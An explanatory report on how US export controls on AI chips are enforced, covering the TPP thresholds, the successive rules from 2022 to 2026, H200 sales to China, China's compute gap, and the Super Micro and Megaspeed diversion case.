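# How controls on AI computing power are enforced: export rules, data centres, cloud providers and the possible move to on-chip mechanisms

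## What compute controls are and where they can be enforced

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Compute controls are government rules on who may buy, hold or rent these chips in large numbers. The United States has the most developed set. Since October 2022 it has required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Its rules also bind many foreign companies, because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology for their production.

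Governments chose to control chips because the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are hard to restrict. Anyone who has a dataset or a published method can copy it and pass it on at almost no cost. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and only one company can use a given chip at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases the standard case for governing AI through its hardware on this difference.

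### From the designer to the cloud customer

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips but does not manufacture them. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the most advanced chips, this is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The foundry or a specialist packaging company then joins each piece of finished silicon, called a die, to stacks of fast memory. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has one processor die and five memory stacks. The later H200 has the same die with six stacks of better memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

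Server builders such as Dell and Super Micro combine the chips, often eight to a machine, with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Some servers go straight to large buyers, while others pass through distributors and resellers, sometimes in several countries, before reaching a data centre. Most AI developers rent chips over a network from a cloud provider, and in early 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated that business outside China. A chip can have a designer in California, a maker in Taiwan, an owner in Malaysia and a user in Shanghai, each subject to a different government.

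### The four enforcement points

A government can check or apply a rule at four places along this chain: the sale, the data centre, the cloud account and the chip.

When chips are sold, officials work from documents. A licence application names the goods, the buyer and the intended use. For AI chips, it must also state the order's combined processing power, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site. Enforcement becomes harder after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that export controls presuppose that somebody can check how a buyer uses the chips, spot diversion through third countries, and stop a barred customer from renting access to chips it is not allowed to buy, but the controls themselves don't provide these abilities.

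Inspectors in a data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers with shipping records and install cameras to show whether any hardware is removed. Satellite images and electricity use give a rougher picture from outside. Counting the chips does not reveal what they are calculating, or for whom.

A cloud provider has better evidence on that point. To bill customers, it must record who used which chips, how many and for how long, and providers commonly log network traffic and power draw as well. Ansari rates these records as usable for regulation today. But each provider's records cover only its own business, and a customer can split a job among several companies. A developer that uses its own chips generates no bills. The name on the account may also belong to a front company.

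The chip is the least developed of the four enforcement points. Engineers have proposed chips that prove where they are by answering timed signals, and chips that stop working when a digital permit runs out. Such a check would stay with the hardware through every resale, which no paper record does. It would also depend on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

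### Three purposes

People defend compute controls with different aims in mind, and they often run the aims together. Each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The oldest aim in current law is to deny chips to a rival state. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on chips, began the American controls on AI chips with its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule cites the resources that China has mobilised to modernise its military. Denial depends mainly on where the chips are and who controls them. It can also be partly effective. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from AI chips made in 2026, and that unlimited sales of the H200 would reduce this to less than seven times as much. Some smuggling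 would narrow a lead of that size but not end it.

Another aim is to enforce safety rules on the training of dangerous models. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until it was revoked in January 2025. Knowing where the chips are is little help in enforcing rules like these, because a regulator needs to know what a company is doing with hardware it may lawfully own. Even one hidden training run could produce a dangerous model.

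Governments might also want to verify an international agreement on AI, if they ever sign one. Scher and Thiergart consider how the United States and China could each check that the other was complying. The party that might cheat would then be a state, with money, engineers and the power to refuse inspectors entry. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) treats the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as the closest model. That agency took about eleven years to establish: seven between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material and the speech that opened serious talks, and another four to negotiate its statute and bring it into force.

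Current chip laws serve mainly to deny access. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited national security and foreign policy as grounds even for its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was meant to regulate the worldwide spread of advanced models and large chip clusters. According to BlueDot, a non-profit that teaches courses on AI safety, the government rescinded the rule that May. The European threshold does have a safety purpose, but it relies on developers to report their own figures. There is no treaty of the kind Scher and Thiergart have in mind.

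Successfully denying chips to a country could help or hurt the other two aims. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make a treaty easier to verify because fewer governments hold enough chips to matter. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls also raise tension between states and give the target country a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Chips from that industry would be missing from all American records from the start.

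### The argument that compute is governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute matters because developers kept getting better models by using more of it. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. They also argue that governments can control compute because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and very few firms produce it. Data, algorithms and human talent do not have all four of these properties. Each property holds in some conditions and weakens in others.

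Large data centres are the easiest to detect. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It also needs permits, a grid connection and a building that satellites can photograph. If the same chips were spread over four sites, each would draw about 6.4 megawatts, as much as many factories and ordinary data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 5,000-chip site that could join others over a network for one large training run. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines anyway. Electricity readings do not settle whether a data centre is running AI, because climate simulations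 and financial models also draw heavy power for long periods. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

Smugglers have good reason to scatter racks across sites instead of housing them on one campus. Being able to detect large data centres therefore helps much more against companies that build openly than against the buyers export controls are meant to stop.

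Excludability is also limited. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, but that power passes to the buyer with the chip. The American government can exclude a Chinese laboratory before the sale, but afterwards it relies on the owner in Malaysia or Singapore to do so. Exclusion also depends on timing. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained leading models on American chips that it had bought legally because the restrictions came late. The same report describes advanced dies made directly for Chinese firms, sometimes in breach of American rules, so controls can fail at the foundry, well before any reseller handles the chips.

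### Measuring a chip

Quantifiability is the property that export law uses most directly. American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, hence the factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

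Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, excluding a shortcut for calculations with many zeros that doubles the advertised figure. Halving this gives a MacTOPS of about 989.5, and 2 × 989.5 × 8 is roughly 15,800. The chip runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which are twice as long, so the result is the same. The formula includes the bit length so that a designer cannot change a chip's rating merely by quoting its speed in another number format.

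Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall in the most tightly controlled class. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area of silicon, which stops buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many small, dense chips. BIS has revised the thresholds and related rules several times since 2022.

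TPP leaves out memory. IFP notes that the H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but is better at inference, the running of a finished model, because it has more memory. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the American limits, yet IFP reported that it was 20 per cent faster than the banned H100 at inference. TPP predicted a chip's training performance fairly well, but it became a poorer guide as more of the value in AI moved to running models.

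A count of chips also doesn't measure what their owner does with them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed would perform 10^26 operations, the old American reporting threshold, in about five months. The owner could spend those months answering chatbot queries instead, and the TPP on the licence application would be the same. The link between compute and capability also changes over time. BlueDot cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, an eightfold fall in two years, so a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated.

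### How few firms there are

The claim that few firms make AI chips is the strongest of the four, if it refers to the top of the supply chain. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the design of data-centre graphics chips, the main type of AI chip, at over 90 per cent. They also reported that one company made most of the world's advanced AI chips and one supplied the machines that print them. China has its own producers, but IFP expected their output of AI chips to reach only 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026. Supply is also hard to expand. IFP later calculated that, if memory supply could not grow, making 100,000 H200s for China might delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

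BIS has used this concentration to place a check at the foundry, where a rule needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies. Under its January 2025 due-diligence rule, a foundry or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume the chip is controlled. It can rebut the presumption with a statement from a designer whom BIS has approved or authorised, but an assurance from any other customer is not enough. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

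The supply chain is not concentrated further down, where there are many distributors, resellers and small cloud companies that open and close easily. Many of them operate where American officials have no authority of their own. Ansari adds that even at the top, the concentration may last only about as long as engineers would need to develop the more ambitious on-chip mechanisms.

### Why enforcement began outside the chip

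The United States already had a law it could use when it decided to restrict AI chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department list controlled goods, require licences for them and prohibit unauthorised transfers. It also allows officials to work abroad, where they can check buyers before a licence is granted and inspect goods after shipment. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules under the act quickly because it doesn't have to ask for public comment first. A rule requiring a new feature inside every chip would have had to wait until someone designed that feature.

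Companies also already had relevant records. Chip designers knew their direct customers, server builders kept shipping papers, and cloud companies had collected usage data for years to bill customers and catch fraud. An investigator could ask for these records without altering any machines.

Regulators cannot ignore the chips already in use. In December 2025, IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on chips from the H100's generation, and it calculated that earlier generations had stayed in use for training leading models for about four years. Sale records, inspections and cloud bills cover these older chips as well as they cover new ones. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could start at once, whereas on-chip location checks would need new chips or an additional processor beside each old one.

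These methods only work if someone grants access. BIS officials abroad must respect the host country's law as far as possible, and in practice a post-shipment visit to a data centre needs the consent of the host government and the data centre's owner.

### The basic terms of American export law

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export or other regulated activity. Some transactions that would otherwise need a licence can go ahead under a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions.

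US export rules still apply to a chip after it has left the United States. If a company in California ships servers to a buyer in Malaysia, that is an export. If the buyer sends them on to Thailand, that is a reexport, meaning a shipment from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security also regulates in-country transfers, which are changes within a country to the end user (whoever finally receives and uses the goods) or the end use (what they do with them). The Malaysian buyer would make one by selling the servers to another company in Malaysia or by putting them to a different use from the one it declared. Any of these steps may need a licence, depending on the chip, the place and the parties. A customer who rents time on the servers from another country receives no shipment, so remote access has needed its own rules.

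Chips made abroad can also fall under the EAR. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over an advanced chip from a foreign factory if the chip, the factory or a major part of the factory is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Such a chip can need an American licence even if it has never been in the United States.

A company that ships a controlled chip without a required licence breaks the rules, whatever it believed about the buyer. But whether a licence is required often depends on what the seller knew about the chip's destination or use. For example, goods that pass through Malaysia on the way to China count as an export to China, so a sale that looks lawful can be illegal if the seller knows the goods are going on to China.

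The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog at New York University, traces the standard in the EAR to 1996 and describes its target as wilful blindness. American anti-bribery law has used the same test since 1988 against companies that pay through an agent and ask no questions. Criminal penalties also require proof that the violation was wilful.

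Under this standard, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance allows exporters to rely on what a customer tells them unless something looks wrong or a specific rule requires more. Once a warning sign, or "red flag", appears, the seller must look into the end use, the end user and the final destination. An order for hundreds of servers from a new company with no data centre would be a red flag. A front company with a plausible website and a leased building might give the seller no reason to ask.

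## The American export rules on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States has rewritten its export rules for AI chips several times since October 2022. Until early 2025 each revision was stricter than the last, usually because Nvidia had designed a chip that fell just outside the limits or because Chinese companies had found chips in other countries. President Trump's administration has since loosened some rules and tightened others. In January 2026 it opened a way to sell China Nvidia's H200, whose processing performance is more than three times the 2022 threshold. In November it extended licence requirements to five more countries.

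### The 2022 limits and the A800

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022, and its limits on chips took effect two weeks later. A chip needed a licence for China if its processing performance reached 4,800, on a scale that BIS later simplified and renamed TPP, and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave the chips idle.

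The Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. It expected about 1,600 more applications a year. The bureau gave only two weeks' notice, and later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both limits and needed a licence. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400. The TPP was still 4,992, but the chip no longer reached both limits. Nvidia then did the same with the H100 to make the H800, which kept the H100's TPP of about 15,800.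 Nvidia could sell it without a licence because its links also ran at 400.

Slower links between chips make training less efficient, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. More than a year before that release, BIS had concluded that some chips outside the limits were nearly as good for training as those the limits covered.

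### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

BIS regulates chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which has a product test and a destination test.

A controlled chip can meet the product test because engineers designed its circuits with American software, or because its factory uses a major piece of equipment, such as an etching machine, made with American technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories have such equipment. Under the 2022 rule, the chip met the destination test if someone involved in the transaction knew that it was going to China, or into a computer or component bound for China.

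Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and hires TSMC to make it. The chip meets the product test because of the machines in TSMC's factory, and the destination test because TSMC knows the customer will take it to China. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to deliver the chip. Under the 2022 rule, the Chinese company also needs a licence to send the design out of China for production if it used certain American software to create it. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggested that recipients abroad check for that licence.

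BIS wrote a broader version for 28 Chinese organisations that were already on its Entity List, a register of organisations subject to extra licence requirements. Another version covers foreign-made items that a supplier knows will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform at least 10^17 operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit numbers.

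Foreign foundries have a strong reason to comply because they depend on American machines and customers. Deception is harder to deal with because the destination test depends on what the foundry knows, and a Chinese company can order through an intermediary that misstates where the chips will go. In January 2025, BIS imposed a presumption that requires foundries to show that a chip falls outside the controls, and extended the destination test to the whole world.

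### The October 2023 revision

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed limit, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China. This ended the exemption for the A800 and H800.

BIS also added the measure that catches small, dense chips:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor die in square millimetres

A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls in the top class if its density is 5.92 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a lower class for data-centre chips that fall short of the top class but that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. It covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could send these chips to China without a full licence if they notified BIS, which then had 25 days to object.

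The revision also covered buyers outside China. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to a long list of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though it would normally approve sales to most of them. Under a new headquarters test, a company based in China, or with an ultimate parent there, needed a licence wherever it wanted the chips, and officials would deny applications by default.

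### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. At that density, the lower class begins at a TPP of 2,400, so the H20 fell short by 32. A chip with a smaller TPP could still fall into the class at a density of 3.2, but the H20's density was too low for that.

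| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China under the 2022 limits | Sale to China under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence until April 2025 |

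The new limits covered processing speed but not memory or the links between chips. Nvidia therefore reduced the H20's processing speed and kept its memory and links fast, which is why it could outperform the H100 at running trained models.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. The rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. These measures were aimed at China's own chipmakers, and a finished H20 with its memory already attached still needed no licence.

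The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 without publishing a new threshold. BIS can notify a company directly that a particular export needs a licence, a power that the 2022 rule includes for supercomputers. Nvidia disclosed that the notice it received covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, and that officials had cited the risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from one quarter to the next. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a newsletter article on Nvidia's results, the company sold none of the chips in China in the quarter that ended in July, but sold about $650 million worth to unrestricted customers elsewhere.

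That summer the administration reversed its position and told Nvidia it would grant H20 licences. In August officials said they expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Officials had meanwhile become more worried about data centres outside China. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the new rule came out, that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies accounted for much of this growth. BIS had too few staff to check every site and no list of their locations.

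In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a worldwide system of chip controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It let the United States and 18 allies buy chips freely and barred sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, could buy chips under conditions.

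A buyer in one of those middle countries could order up to about 1,700 H100s (a total TPP of roughly 27 million) under a licence exception. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap, shared by all exporters to that country, of about 50,000 H100s. This was about half as many as Elon Musk's xAI was then putting in a single cluster. A company could exceed the cap by becoming a validated end user and accepting security requirements and inspections. A large American cloud provider could get one such authorisation for all the middle countries, while a company from the United Arab Emirates would need one for each. The rule also controlled the weights, or learned parameters, of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

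Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule in public. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND told ChinaTalk that he had never seen such a public backlash against export controls. He thought some companies might be protesting loudly because a new administration could drop the rule. Patel expected a real loss for Nvidia because the West did not have enough data-centre space to take every blocked chip. Heim also pointed out that the rule did not stop Chinese companies from using chips over a network.

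Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the decision to protests from industry and allied governments.

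The replacement took eighteen months, and the old text stayed in the regulations until then. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test into its own worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was now ignoring. Exporters asked whether the test was still in force. If it wasn't, a Chinese company could lawfully buy H100s for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the headquarters test had applied all along. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that BIS had suspended only the obligations that the Diffusion Rule created, and that the headquarters test was older. BIS also told genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules that they could keep using chips they already had until further notice. A seller who had read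 the May 2025 announcement as suspending the headquarters test too learned a year later that it might have broken the law.

### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026 the administration allowed a much more powerful chip than the H20 into China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 limits had not covered memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory.

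Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800, so it qualifies comfortably. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and only just qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which is too high to qualify.

The rule requires applicants to certify that their exports will not delay any order from an American customer or take foundry capacity away from chips for the American market. They must also certify that total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States, and that the Chinese buyer will check its own customers. The applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the application.

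The concession applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia shipped an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, officials would still presume denial, so the chip has to travel to America first. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that this detour lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff when the chip arrives. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports. Because of the headquarters test, a Chinese company may now apply on favourable terms to use H200s in Shanghai, but officials still presume denial if it wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

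Tang and Tran describe the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, so the comparison holds for training. It exaggerates the difference for running finished models, because memory bandwidth matters more there and the H200 has only about a fifth more of it. Tang and Tran also cite an estimate that the cap would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

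The laboratory test and the sales cap are easy to check because the test takes place in the United States and Nvidia holds the sales figures. The conditions on Chinese buyers are much harder to enforce. Tang and Tran note that a buyer can move chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company, and that American officials have little leverage inside China. The licence could therefore limit how many H200s China buys, but it does little to prevent their military use.

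### The five-country requirement of November 2026

The long-promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed most of the old rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster report that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception for chip manufacturing.

The new rule restored the 2023 licence requirements for countries that already had them and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these five presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. By then, federal prosecutors and congressional investigators had spent months on cases involving servers that allegedly reached China through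 South-East Asia. The rule also restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are located.

Buyers with headquarters in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the five-country requirement. The supplier must instead file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). For example, a shipment of chips to a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia needs no licence under this provision, but a shipment of the same chips to a Malaysian company's data centre there does.

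The Diffusion Rule had also favoured American cloud providers, but it covered most of the world and set national caps. The new requirement covers fewer countries and sets no cap. BIS should therefore have fewer licences to process, but smugglers can look for a country that is not on the list. The administration seems to have expected this. Stan reports that the Commerce Department said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

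BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen such a thing. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change again.

### Has China run short of computing power?

Researchers usually compare Chinese and American computing power in H100 equivalents, which they calculate by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it overrates chips that have a high peak speed but are awkward to use.

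One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), last updated on 6 November, estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and can supply 170 megawatts to its computing equipment. Epoch AI put this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, while a standard Nvidia server draws about 1.3 kilowatts for each actual H100. The extra power use raises Huawei's costs but doesn't stop it from building, because China has plenty of electricity. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

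Seven per cent of the largest American site's computing power is still a lot. If Huawei could run Horinger's chips at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips would perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. China is far behind in total computing power, but a Chinese company could still train a large model by concentrating its chips on the job.

Huawei's main difficulty in making more chips is getting high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in 2024. In a separate forecast, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would widen from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these gaps would give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and about 100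 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, reaches a similar conclusion. It calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would still make less than half as many as Nvidia. In January 2026, leading figures in the Chinese industry played down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

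None of this measures how much of the gap the controls caused. Nvidia was well ahead of Huawei before 2022 and would probably have stayed ahead without them. The clearest effect of the rules is to limit China's purchases of Nvidia chips and of the memory and machines that Huawei needs to make its own. That effect was smaller than the dates of the rules suggest, because the A800, H800 and H20 were each legal to sell to China for a year or more.

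### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of the controls argue that they will eventually make the United States lose its hold on the Chinese market. A developer who can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. If Western chips are unavailable, developers have to make the Chinese ones work. Huawei then earns the revenue and learns about faults from its customers, which helps it make the chips easier for later customers to use.

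A member of Congress raised this warning in a comment on the 2022 rule, passing on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American chips. In the October 2023 rule, which widened the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about restrictions that other countries did not match, and meant to keep its own as narrow as possible.

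Chinese customers appear to be switching to domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to support some training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Geopolitechs reports that a Huawei executive has said Chinese firms have largely overcome the American restrictions, though Huawei has an interest in convincing customers of this.

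Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chips anyway and had been developing them for years before the AI boom. They can also point to Beijing's response when the United States offered the H200. Beijing approved imports selectively, in some cases on condition that the buyer also took a minimum quantity of domestic chips, and reportedly told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they were necessary. Tang and Tran conclude that China may use the H200 as a stopgap until its own industry can supply more.

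Beijing's response is good evidence against the hope that H200 sales will keep China dependent on Nvidia. It is weaker evidence of what China would have done without the 2022 rule, because by 2026 Chinese officials had seen Washington permit and then ban one chip after another, and had reason to be cautious about the next offer.

The case for the controls is stronger on supply. Huawei had plenty of potential customers in 2026 but not enough memory, so extra demand could not have increased its output much in the short run. Chinese alternatives can develop faster in software, because any developer with access to Chinese chips can help improve the tools. The controls may therefore be strengthening Huawei's software while restrictions on memory and machines hold back its production.

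The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Even the million or so that Tang and Tran mention would exceed a year of comparable Chinese production. Over the next two or three years, selling chips would therefore add more to China's computing power than the controls could add by encouraging Huawei. The balance could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories solve their memory and manufacturing problems. Keeping the controls despite that risk makes more sense to someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive than to someone who expects a long commercial contest.

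All these comparisons leave out chips that entered China illegally. Nobody has published a reliable count of them, and ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how its rules are being evaded unless sellers and cloud providers find out who their customers are.

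## Super Micro and Megaspeed: servers allegedly diverted to China

The fullest public account of how restricted chips may have reached China comes from a criminal case in New York. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server builder, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers without a licence. In December they added to the case a Chinese businessman who they allege was buying servers for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that American officials had been investigating since 2024. Prosecutors have not charged either company.

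Super Micro, Nvidia and the American and Singaporean governments tried most of the checks that don't rely on the chip itself, including customer screening, audits, site visits and requests for sales records. Several of these raised suspicions early, but nobody has yet publicly accounted for all the servers.

### Who is charged

| Person | Role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder of Super Micro; senior vice president and board member when charged | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
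| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office when charged | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Broker and contractor for Super Micro | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Owner and chief executive of a Chinese electronics company | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

The U.S. Department of Justice's March announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, lists three counts against Liaw, Chang and Sun. Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. A superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier version, brings the same three charges against Shao, Liaw and Chang. The department announced it on 8 December in *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding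 Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

Sun first pleaded not guilty but signed a plea agreement in September, Farrell (2026) reports in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*. The plea establishes Sun's guilt but does not prove the case against Liaw. Liaw denies the charges, and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

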